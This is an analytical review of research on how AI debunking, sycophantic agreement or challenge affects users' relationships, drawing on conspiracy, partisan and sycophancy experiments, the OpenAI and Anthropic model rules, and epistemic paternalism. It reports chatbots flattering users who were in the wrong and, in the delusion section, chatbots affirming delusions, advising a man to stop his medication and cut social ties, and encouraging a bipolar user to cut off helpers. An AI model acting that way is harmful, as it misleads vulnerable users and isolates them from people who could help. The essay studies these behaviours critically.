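The decline from 13.3 to 6.0 points with the single message was statistically significant (p = .011), while the decline with the standard dialogue was not (p = .240). But the two versions did not differ significantly from each other (p = .267), so these results don't establish that conversation is better than a message at reaching people whose friends agree with them. Costello and colleagues also ran these tests after collecting the data, alongside tests of many other characteristics, so one or two low p-values could be due to chance. Since the decline appeared with both versions, embedded beliefs are probably somewhat harder to change with either.

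If the single message really is weaker, the AI summaries proposed for the top of search results would be weaker too when people read them without replying. They would have the least effect on people surrounded by fellow believers, and would also be less likely to disturb those people's relationships.

Because the question covers only agreement, a high score does not necessarily mean that a person would lose much socially by giving up the belief. In each of the 2024 experiments, more than a quarter of the theories participants named were about aliens or the assassination of John F. Kennedy. A father and daughter might both think the CIA killed Kennedy but discuss it only when a documentary is on. The daughter would score high on embeddedness but lose almost nothing by changing her mind.

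The score can also understate how much a user could lose socially. A woman whose whole social life is an online flat-earth group might not think of its members as people close to her, and her family might all think the Earth is round. She would score near zero even though she could lose every friend she talks to.

### Attitudes towards the people a theory accuses

Some conspiracy theories accuse a whole group of people, so someone who drops one might get on better with members of that group. The ADL report tested a first step towards this, whether debunking leads people to view the group more favourably, with 1,224 Americans who thought at least one of six antisemitic theories was more likely true than false. Participants rated how favourably they viewed Jews from 0 to 100. Some then had a debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others talked with it about working from home. A third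 group also talked with it about working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

Belief fell by 13.1 points more after debunking than after the unrelated chat. Attitudes towards Jews hardly changed on average. Favourability rose by 0.95 points more after debunking than after the unrelated chat, a difference that chance could explain.

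The improvement came from the 266 people who had started below 50. Among them, the debunking dialogue raised favourability by 7.33 points relative to the unrelated chat and by 6.07 points relative to the warning message. People who read the warning also had a reason to give a more acceptable answer, but the warning alone did not improve favourability as much, so embarrassment probably doesn't explain the improvement.

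It is unclear whether the improvement lasted. When 896 of the participants answered again 35 to 44 days later, some of the change in attitudes appeared to remain. The ADL report estimates that 53% of it did among those who had started out unfavourable. This estimate uses each person's immediate change to predict their later change, but something other than the dialogue could have affected both. Costello and colleagues used the same method in their study of the Trump and Kirk shootings and treat its results as "merely suggestive". A direct comparison of the ADL groups found no significant difference in attitudes at the follow-up, although it involved too few people to rule out a modest one.

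Thinking better of Jews in general also does not necessarily improve a participant's relationships. Some participants may not know any Jews. Others may now get on better with a Jewish colleague but worse with an uncle who still believes the theory. The survey measured views of 11 religious, ethnic and regional groups. People who believe the theory were not among them, so the survey could have detected improved views of Jews but not worsened views of believers.

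### Conversations about political parties

Experiments on hostility between American political parties come closer to social life because one of them offered participants a conversation with a real person. Some of these experiments correct false beliefs about what the other side thinks, though they are not debunking experiments. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 Democrats and Republicans. In most of them, a chatbot played a typical member of the other party.

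In one study, 500 people talked with the chatbot about environmental policy for ten minutes. Beforehand, Democrats had underestimated Republicans' support for environmentally friendly products, believing that the average Republican opposed them. After the conversation, participants estimated the other party's views more accurately and felt 4.3 points warmer towards it on a 100-point scale. Those whose estimates ended up most accurate also tended to warm the most. This study had no comparison group. In a later study with three groups, Democrats who had talked with a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2, compared with about 17 for those who had discussed cats and dogs or played a video game.

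In another study, 1,069 participants spent five minutes with a chatbot, then chose between talking for three minutes with a real member of the other party and spending three minutes reflecting on their own death. Everyone then had to do what they had chosen. Of those who had discussed immigration with a chatbot from the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

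The difference is modest, and three minutes with a stranger is very different from a friendship. Still, this is a rare case in which talking with an AI changed whether people dealt with another person. The conversation made some of them more willing to talk to someone, which is slight evidence against the worry that people will talk to AI instead of each other.

The warmer feelings faded quickly. In a final study of 1,104 Democrats, the effect fell from 0.46 standard deviations immediately after the conversation to 0.05 a week later, which was indistinguishable from zero. When Lira Luttges and colleagues combined this study with the three-group one, a small effect of 0.12 remained after a week.

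AI conversations can also make people feel more distant from their own side. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers compared the other groups with people whose chatbot posed as a member of their own party and agreed with them.

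People whose opposing-party chatbot agreed with them felt 4.27 points warmer towards the other party. People whose own-party chatbot disagreed with them felt 2.28 points cooler towards their own party and saw its members as 5.36 points further from them on the issue. When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, almost all the effects had disappeared, except that people whose own-party chatbot had disagreed still saw their party as 3.89 points further away, nearly three-quarters of the original difference.

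The only effect that clearly lasted a month was a greater sense of distance from the participant's own group. These participants had changed their idea of where their own side stood, but not noticeably their own views on the issue. This suggests that a user could come to feel less at home in a group without giving up any of its beliefs. Kim and colleagues count cooler feelings towards one's own party as a reduction in polarisation, and the debunking researchers count ignoring believers as a success. Both may be right that these changes are good for society, but either change could lead a user to lose some friends.

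This evidence has two weaknesses. Every participant talked with a chatbot about politics, including the comparison group, whose chatbot claimed to belong to their party and agreed with them. That may have made them feel closer to their party, which could explain part of the lasting difference. Also, unlike these chatbots, ordinary assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT don't claim to belong to a party, so a user who hears a counterargument from one learns nothing directly about what fellow Democrats or Republicans think.

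### Missing follow-ups and missing people

No debunking experiment appears to have tracked participants' relationships, although several surveyed participants again later. Costello and colleagues (2024) resurveyed 631 participants after ten days and 529 after two months. The antisemitism study had 896 returning participants, and the study of Charlie Kirk's killing had 872. The surveys asked about conspiracy theories or attitudes towards broad groups, but not whether participants had told anyone about their change of mind or how anyone had reacted.

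A result from the Kirk follow-up makes this omission more important. Costello and colleagues found that about a month after the dialogues, people who had gone through debunking scored 3.3 points lower than other participants on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that hidden groups control world events. The difference is only borderline significant (p = .044). If it is real, some participants had moved away from several beliefs that their friends might hold, not just the one they discussed.

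The other problem is how participants were selected. Most of the debunking experiments relied on paid survey-takers and required coherent written answers to open questions. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues excluded 483 of 2,082 entrants for using mobile devices. Across both studies, 56% of participants had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over, and only 45% were Christian, compared with 62% of the population. The shortage of religious people matters because those who leave strict religious communities face some of the clearest social losses.

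Costello and colleagues point out that people signed up without knowing the study was about conspiracy theories, so believers had no special reason to avoid it. But someone who distrusts universities may never join a survey panel. Even some former believers stayed out of Matthias and colleagues' interviews because they were suspicious of research, and current members would probably be more wary.

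In the same study, 5.1% of people in the standard dialogue dropped out after it began, compared with 2.4% in the unrelated chat and 0.8% of those who read a single message. These numbers are small, and a dialogue takes longer than reading a message, but some of those who left may have been the people who most disliked having their theory challenged.

Most of those who stayed probably had no community built around their theory. In the antisemitism study, about half of the people who completed the first survey and passed its attention check qualified as believers in at least one of the six theories, which is too many for most of them to be members of organised groups.

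We can learn little about active members from these samples. Suppose one believer in 50 belongs to a community that would reject them for changing their mind. This figure is invented, and the true share among survey-takers may be lower. The standard dialogue in the second study of *Just the Facts* had 336 participants, so about seven of them would belong to such a community. Even if two of the seven changed their minds and lost most of their friends, this would barely affect the results of a survey of all participants' friendships.

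The nearest substitute for active members is people who say a theory is extremely important to how they see the world. In the 2024 experiments, debunking lowered these people's belief by 5.8 points relative to the control group (plausible range 0.3 to 11.4). Active members might therefore resist a debunking dialogue more than most people, and those who did would lose little socially.

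## Whether agreeing with users protects their relationships better than challenging them

An assistant that agrees with users might protect their friendships with people who share their beliefs, since correcting a user could give them a reason to fall out with those friends. But most users also know people who see things differently, and an assistant that always takes the user's side could make those relationships harder.

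A sycophantic assistant affirms the user's views and reasoning whether or not they are sound. A neutral assistant sets out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a challenging assistant questions the user's views and offers counterarguments. Most experiments that compare them concern quarrels and personal decisions, not beliefs that hold a group together, so applying their results to people who share such beliefs is an inference.

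### Agreement in a quarrel

Assistants often side with users who are in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged that all of these posters behaved badly. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

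A model's affirmation can be hard to notice. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this unconventional behaviour seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Models rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead affirmed them in neutral, academic language.

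Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being a poster whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a disapproving AI. Everyone then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

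| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, discussed over eight turns | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures show how much higher or lower ratings were after sycophantic replies than after disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7. The effects were smallest for real disputes, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than an AI can learn in eight turns. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote letters to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the letters written after disapproving replies included an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

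Neither the warmth of the reply nor the belief that a person had written it made a detectable difference to either rating. This lends some support to the weak version of the social-cost view, because it suggests that an assistant can disagree warmly without losing the effect. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, which may be how agreement does its damage.

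These results count against the idea that agreement is safe, but they only measure intentions. The researchers did not ask the other people in these disputes whether anyone apologised, or whether an apology helped. More apologies are also not always better. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real disputes, and a woman whose husband regularly belittles her may need support more than a reason to apologise.

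### Three weeks of personal advice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging GPT-4o assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, choosing from 16 topics. The researchers wrote the topics so that the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

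| Measure | Sycophantic assistant compared with neutral | Could chance explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social interactions (1 to 7) | 5.51, against 5.70 | Unlikely (p = .022) |
| Time spent with other people | Almost the same | Yes (p = .719) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | Yes (p = .295) |
| How much more understood people felt by humans than by the AI | 0.13 points, against 0.56 | Very unlikely (p < .001) |
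| Preference for advice from close friends and family over advice from the AI (1 to 7) | 0.37 points weaker | Unlikely (p = .034) |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | Yes (p = .861) |

The difference in satisfaction is small. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen user of the neutral assistant would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time. Both groups were well above the midpoint of the scale. People who used the sycophantic assistant saw others about as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less. Participants with weaker social networks showed no greater change in the study's main outcomes, so the effect was not confined to lonely people.

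Ibrahim and colleagues think people judge their friends against the AI. A friend who asks awkward questions might seem hard work after an assistant that sympathises immediately. In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant, then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Compared with the neutral group, those who used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26 standard deviations).

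The three-week study provides weaker evidence for this explanation. Statistically, the narrower gap between feeling understood by people and feeling understood by the AI accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the gap depends partly on how well people think their friends understand them, and someone who feels misunderstood by friends will probably enjoy their company less, whatever they think of an AI. By itself, feeling understood by the AI did not account for the difference in satisfaction.

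It is also unclear which assistant changed people's satisfaction. The researchers asked about satisfaction in surveys during the three weeks, but the group with no assistant took only the first and last surveys, so it can't serve as a comparison. The sycophantic assistant may have made people less satisfied, or the neutral one may have made them more satisfied, for instance by helping them see a friend's point of view.

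The most useful evidence for choosing between agreeing and challenging would be how satisfied users of the challenging assistant were with their friends. The main paper does not report this, but anyone could calculate it from the researchers' published data. If people do compare their friends with the AI, users of the challenging assistant should have been more satisfied with their friends than users of the sycophantic one, because they felt less understood by their assistant. This is only a prediction, and being contradicted 12 times in three weeks might also make people irritable with their friends.

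The paper does report that, compared with the other group, people who used the sycophantic assistant found it more helpful, felt better after talking with it and were more certain of their views. They also intended more strongly to follow its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the advice from the other two assistants. That combination could harm a relationship if, for example, a user followed advice to end a friendship that a conversation could have saved.

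People may not choose the assistant that is better for their relationships. In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three assistants, without labels, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

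Users may also discount a challenge because they think the chatbot making it is biased. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes three experiments in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Users might therefore distrust an assistant that challenged everything, or stop using it, before it could help their relationships.

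### Why a single conversation affected apologies but not blame

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people had become less satisfied because the sycophantic assistant had turned them against the friends and relatives they discussed. In the test, 1,099 people talked to either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant about a conflict. After one conversation, the sycophantic assistant had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

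This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that one sycophantic conversation made people surer they were right and less willing to make amends. The most likely explanation is that Cheng's team compared sycophancy with disapproval, while Ibrahim's team compared it with neutrality. Both results would follow if disapproval changes people's minds and agreement mostly does not. For example, average willingness to apologise might be 4.5 after agreement, 4.6 after a neutral reply and 5.0 after disapproval. Cheng's comparison would then show a clear effect and Ibrahim's almost none.

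Cheng and colleagues, whose experiments had no neutral condition, report that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval, which is a reason to expect this pattern. A user who says he shouted at his brother and gets back a balanced list of considerations may conclude that shouting was reasonable.

The teams also measured different things. A man can be sure he was right to leave his sister's wedding early without blaming her for being upset. He can also understand exactly how she feels and still see no need to apologise. Chance is a less convincing explanation. If Ibrahim's two groups were about equal in size, the experiment was probably large enough to detect effects as big as those Cheng's team found for real disputes.

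If the choice of comparison does explain the results, challenging users may help them more than agreeing harms them, at least in one conversation. Staying neutral would then give up most of that benefit. Being vague about a belief that a user shares with friends may also fail to protect those friendships, because the user may take vagueness for agreement. An experiment that used agreeing, challenging and neutral assistants and asked both sets of questions could test this directly.

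### What people say next to someone who disagrees

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched participants talk to another person, which neither of the previous two teams did. Their results are the best evidence in favour of agreeing with users.

Researchers asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student discussed the question for about five minutes with a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or gave arguments on both sides. The students then chatted by text for about ten minutes with a member of the research team, who followed a script, disagreeing with them at first and gradually moving towards consensus.

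| Chatbot | Students | Changed their opinion | Replies that agreed with the person | Replies that disagreed with the person | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 27 | 59% | 31% | 14% | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 33% | 49% | 12% | 5.17 |
| Balanced | 29 | 31% | 39% | 11% | 5.49 |

Students whose chatbot had agreed with them were more agreeable to the next person, even though that person disagreed with them. Song and colleagues suggest that the students had picked up the chatbot's manner. Students whose chatbot had opposed them more often gave replies with no clear position, such as "yes and no", but open disagreement was about equally rare in all three groups.

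The chatbots may also have affected what students noticed about their discussion partners. Among students who liked their partner, those in the opposing group mostly praised the partner's reasoning, while those in the other groups more often mentioned friendliness. Someone who has just practised arguing might listen more closely to a friend's reasons, which could help in a disagreement about facts.

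The evidence for these differences is weak. For agreeable replies, only the gap between the opposing and reinforcing groups was statistically significant. The test treated 502 replies as independent, although each student wrote about six, so a few very agreeable students could have strongly influenced the result. The partner also hosted the session and could watch the student's shared screen. According to the paper, the partner had no access to the chatbot conversation, but a partner who glimpsed it might have unintentionally behaved differently.

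The opposing chatbot changed significantly more opinions than the balanced one, but not significantly more than the reinforcing one. The researchers compared opinions before and after the chatbot conversation, so the changes happened before students met the other person, although the paper's introduction places them in the later discussion. The researchers also counted a move to "not sure" as a change. Almost a third of students changed their answer even after a balanced conversation, which suggests that many had no firm opinion to begin with.

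The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, which was already several years old when the paper appeared. The model's age probably matters less than the partner's script, which required every discussion to end in agreement. A real friend could have become angry or changed the subject. The students also had nothing at stake, because the topic was abstract and they would never need to deal with the partner again.

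These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because it is much easier to be pleasant to a stranger in a debate than to admit fault in one's own quarrel. An assistant that agreed with a woman about vaccines might leave her in a good mood for dinner with her sceptical sister. If the two had already fallen out over vaccines, the same assistant might also convince her that she had nothing to apologise for.

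### When an assistant agrees with a delusion

Agreeing with a shared belief can keep a user close to the people who share it. But a delusion, a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence, is usually shared by almost no one else, so an assistant that affirms it supports the user against nearly everyone they know.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. Some users believed they had discovered new physics, and others believed their chatbot was conscious. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority judgement of human raters in 77.9% of a sample. By these labels, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. They also sometimes dismissed evidence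 against the user's theory.

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such an episode. Some described strained relationships, along with lost sleep and money. The study probably overlaps with the one by Moore and colleagues, who say they interviewed many of the same people in parallel work.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists worse outcomes that journalists have reported. In one case, which Kashmir Hill reported in 2025, a man developed delusions about living in a simulation, and his chatbot advised him to stop his prescribed medication, take more ketamine and cut all social ties. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user with bipolar disorder to cut off the people who were helping, and the user later went to hospital with psychosis. In a third, ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed a man's belief that others were persecuting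 him, and he later killed his mother and himself.

In the first two cases, the chatbot urged the user to break with other people. Families may also break with the user, and researchers have begun to ask about this. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports from users and people who knew them. Its survey included a question about whether the person had stopped engaging in real-world relationships, and listed divorce and loss of child custody among the possible harms.

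None of this shows how common such breakdowns are. Moore and colleagues recruited many of their participants through a support group, included people whose stories had already appeared in the press, and left out chat logs that showed no delusions. They acknowledge that the sample is not representative. If one in a million of 300 million chatbot users had such a breakdown, there would be 300 cases, more than the 185 reports. The true rate could also be much higher, since most families would never contact a journalist or a researcher.

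The cases are also weak evidence about causes. Several of the people in *Lost in Delusion* already had a serious mental illness, which can damage relationships on its own. Someone who is already isolated from family may spend more time with a chatbot, so the isolation could come before the delusion. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare such users with similar people who used chatbots as much and came to no harm. But the cases do show that an assistant can urge a vulnerable person to cut off the people best placed to notice that something is wrong.

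### The argument for social friction

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote a commentary in *Science* on the findings of Cheng's team, titled *In defense of social friction* (2026). Perry holds that sycophantic AI distorts people's social judgments and behaviour. Myra Cheng made a related point to Stanford University, saying that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, although friction can be productive for healthy relationships. One way to reconstruct the argument is:

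1. People learn how their behaviour affects others partly from others' objections.
2. Objections are unpleasant, so people are tempted to take their problems to someone who will not object.
3. A sycophantic assistant is always available and almost never objects.
4. Therefore, people who rely on one will miss objections that could have helped them keep their relationships in good repair.

The experiments on quarrels support the first step, since people who met with disapproval were more willing to make amends. The choices people made among the three assistants provide some evidence for the second. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry says that sycophantic comments make us feel good.

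Polls suggest that many people already discuss personal matters with AI, although the figures depend on the question. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lower figures for using chatbots for personal support, at 12% of teenagers and just over 20% of young adults. Only the first figure is about using AI in place of people, and it doesn't show whether those teenagers now talk to their friends less.

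The conclusion has less support than the steps leading to it. People who used a sycophantic assistant for three weeks spent as much time with others as people who used a neutral one, and were no less humble about their opinions. They were more inclined to ask the AI for advice, but the study did not show that they had stopped hearing objections from friends. Three weeks may be too short for social skills to decline, or friends may object even when nobody asks them.

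Friction is not always useful, either. Former flat-earthers who received angry calls and abuse learned only to stay away. An objection is most likely to help when it comes from someone who wants the relationship to continue. A challenging assistant can raise the same objection, but it has no relationship with the user to repair. If people find it easier to hear criticism from an AI than from a friend, even a challenging assistant could replace conversations they would otherwise have had with their friends.

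An assistant can also address a belief separately from a quarrel about it. Suppose a man has stopped speaking to his daughter because she vaccinated her children. The assistant could correct him about vaccines, question how he treated her, or do both. Cheng's results suggest that questioning his behaviour would make him more willing to apologise, and he could apologise while still believing vaccines are dangerous. If his friends share the belief, apologising might also harm those friendships less than changing his mind would.

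## Whether an assistant can weigh social costs without misleading the user

An assistant can take a user's relationships into account without misleading them, because most of the decisions involved in correcting someone are not about the facts. The assistant has to decide whether to bring up a false belief that the user hasn't asked about, when to do it, how to phrase it, how much to explain and what help to offer afterwards.

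An assistant misleads a user when it creates a false impression or protects one the user is trying to check. By that standard, it has some freedom in each decision.

| Decision | What the assistant can adjust | What would mislead the user |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to raise it | It can let a passing remark go | Staying silent after the user asks it to check for mistakes |
| When | It can wait until a funeral is over | Waiting until the user has made a choice that depends on the answer |
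| How | It can be warm and explain why sensible people believe the claim | Describing a settled question as open |
| How much | It can answer in two sentences and offer more | Leaving out the fact that would change the user's decision |
| What help to offer | It can suggest ways to talk to friends | Predicting the friends' reaction as if it knew them |

Silence is the hardest to judge. Cheng and colleagues reported that people often read a neutral reply as approval, and they may read silence the same way. If a woman says her group's detox diet is curing her son's lead poisoning and asks for recipes, an assistant that supplies them without comment has said nothing false, but she could reasonably conclude that it saw no problem. The same silence would do little harm if she had mentioned a false story about the origin of pancakes.

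Shorter answers are honest if they keep the main point, but they may still change users' minds. In *Just the Facts*, short replies changed minds about as well as long ones.

An assistant can check a borderline case by asking whether it could tell the user what it was doing. It could say "I kept this short because you're at work," but "I was vague because I thought your friends would drop you" fails the test because the user would immediately ask for the real answer. The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a similar test of publicity for lies in *Lying* (1978).

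### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026, which is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A user's dependence on a group is one of those circumstances, so care gives the assistant a reason to consider it, though honesty limits how the assistant can act on it.

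The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier shows how such values can turn into rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the older rules are a reasonable guide, although OpenAI may have changed some of them. Several bear on corrections:

- **Omissions.** By default, the assistant should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. White lies to make someone feel better are also out.
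- **Sycophancy.** The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question or which side they take.
- **Persuasion.** The assistant may gently correct a factual error but should not try to persuade. In OpenAI's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model replies that scientists disagree but that it isn't there to persuade anyone.
- **Relationships.** The assistant should support the user's connection to the wider world, and must not become a companion who draws the user away from other people.

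The rule on omissions counts heavily against the strong version of the social-cost view. A developer or user can override the rule with an explicit instruction, but the assistant can't infer an exception from context. For example, a man could ask the assistant not to tell him whether his family's beliefs are true, but without such a request it couldn't decide, from a guess about his family, that he would prefer a comforting answer.

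The rule on persuasion creates a different problem for the evidence-only view. A debunking dialogue goes well beyond a gentle correction. OpenAI allows it when the user asks, as in its example of someone who says taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind. The first draft, shared in May 2024, already discouraged persuasion with the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (OpenAI, 2024).

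In the 2025 version, the rule on relationships formally outranks the rule on honesty, because neither users nor developers can override it. Even so, it would be a considerable stretch to read it as requiring the assistant to soften the truth to protect friendships. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the rule as discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant, and a plain answer about vaccines contributes to neither by itself. An assistant that told a user to drop her vaccine-sceptical friends might well break the rule.

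None of these rules deals directly with a true answer that could make the user lose friends, but two other passages in the 2025 version come close. OpenAI wanted the assistant to be open about possible side effects of its advice, particularly ones the user's request didn't imply. In one example, a user who has told the assistant about saving for a house asks for a resignation letter, and the assistant points out the risk to those savings before writing it. A warning about friction with a user's family would follow the same pattern, though losing a friend over a fact is further from what OpenAI discussed there.

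Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are at least as strict about honesty. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) rules out white lies and false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put it compassionately, but should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It should also avoid flattery and avoid encouraging reliance on itself that doesn't serve the person. *Claude’s new constitution* names balancing honesty with compassion as one of the difficult tradeoffs on which Anthropic offers Claude advice. That advice fits the weak version of the social-cost view well, but has no special rule for beliefs that hold a group together.

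Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard of honesty than many people follow with their friends. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz remarks that many good people tell white lies more liberally than he does. He also quotes Anthropic's explanation that honesty matters for Claude partly because it is central to human ethics and partly because Claude's position and influence differ from a person's.

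Published rules describe how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow its Model Spec, and the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured is another reason not to assume that models behave as intended.

### Deciding for other people what they should know

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term epistemic paternalism in a 1991 article on controlling the information that reaches people. In one of his main examples, American judges can keep relevant evidence from a jury, such as a defendant's past crimes, if they expect jurors to give it too much weight. The judges do this without asking the jurors whether they want to hear it. Goldman argues that this can be justified when it makes the jury more likely to reach the truth.

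In *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defines epistemic paternalism as interfering with how people inquire, without consulting them, in order to improve what they believe or know. He thinks this is sometimes necessary because people are biased and too confident to fix their own biases. He would allow it only when the evidence suggests that it very probably improves the beliefs of those affected, and when moral and practical considerations don't count against it.

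Neither philosopher's argument supports softening a correction to protect a friendship. A judge excludes evidence to make the jury's beliefs more accurate, but an assistant that dodges a question about vaccines to protect a friendship leaves the user's beliefs less accurate. That is ordinary paternalism through control of information. Anyone who defends it needs a different argument, one that explains why the assistant should get to manage an adult's friendships.

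Some attempts to change beliefs fit the definition of epistemic paternalism much better. An AI account that replies unasked to a conspiracy post to improve the poster's beliefs is at least close to it. So is a coach like Chip, whose users couldn't see its full instructions. Someone who opens DebunkBot to test a theory has agreed to the attempt, so the objection doesn't apply.

In a 2018 article on the limits of epistemic paternalism, Emma Bullock argues that its defenders face a dilemma. If better beliefs are valuable because they make a person's life go better, then whoever interferes must also consider the rest of that life, including friendships, and epistemic paternalism becomes ordinary paternalism. If better beliefs are valuable in themselves, it is hard to see why that value should justify interfering with someone who hasn't asked.

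This is a serious problem for unrequested corrections, especially persistent ones. It is not a problem when the assistant answers a question, because the assistant is helping with an inquiry the user started. Bullock's argument also allows correcting people for the sake of others, as when a false belief endangers a child.

The assistant could avoid most of the difficulty by asking permission, for example by saying, "There's good research on that, if you'd like to hear about it." The offer isn't perfectly neutral, because people rarely make one like it when they agree with a claim, so a perceptive user will guess what the research found. But the user can still decline to hear the argument, and the assistant hasn't manoeuvred them into it.

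Ahlstrom-Vij's case for interfering rests on human bias and overconfidence, but AI developers have biases too, and their models make confident mistakes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives respect for autonomy as a reason not to have models judge for themselves what is good for society. On that approach, an assistant should tell Tom the truth about the climate because he asked, not because it has added up the benefits to 300 million people and found that they favour telling him.

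### The example of misattributed paternity

Genetic counsellors have long faced a similar choice. While testing a family for something else, a counsellor may discover that a child's presumed father is not the biological father, which is known as misattributed paternity. Telling the family could break up a marriage.

Suppose a couple whose child has cystic fibrosis wants to know the risk for their next child. A child develops the disease only after inheriting a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. If both parents are carriers, each has a one in two chance of passing on the faulty copy, so the risk is one in four. A test then shows that the husband is not a carrier. Laboratory error and a new mutation are possible, but the most likely explanation may be that another man fathered the affected child. In that case, the risk for a child the couple has together is close to zero.

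The counsellor now finds it hard to keep quiet about paternity without misleading the couple about the risk. If she tells them the risk is one in four, they may give up on having another child because of a false number. If she gives the true figure, the husband may ask how they came to have a child with the condition, and she would have to invent an explanation to keep the secret.

In 1994, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended that when genetic testing reveals misattributed parentage, counsellors tell the mother but not volunteer the finding to her partner. In 2015, the American Society of Human Genetics advised against disclosing such findings unless a clear medical benefit outweighed the potential harm. Counsellors can also warn families before the test that it might reveal unexpected relationships, so that people can decide whether they still want it.

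This practice gives some support to letting a passing remark go, since experienced professionals accept that they need not volunteer every fact they learn, especially one that could do great harm and little good. It also supports warning people in advance, but it gives less support to dodging a question, because the cystic fibrosis case shows how quickly staying silent to protect someone can lead to lying.

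The parallel has limits. The counsellor has duties to both partners, and the secret is partly the mother's, whereas the safety of vaccines is public information that the user can look up. A counsellor can also meet the couple and arrange follow-up, while an assistant usually knows the family only from what one member has typed.

### What the assistant doesn't know

Users tend to describe their friends and relatives when something has gone wrong. A woman who has just argued with her brother may call her family controlling, and he might tell a very different story. An assistant could also judge a group by its reputation. It might have learned that some churches shun people who leave and assume that a user's congregation does too, when several former members still have dinner with current ones.

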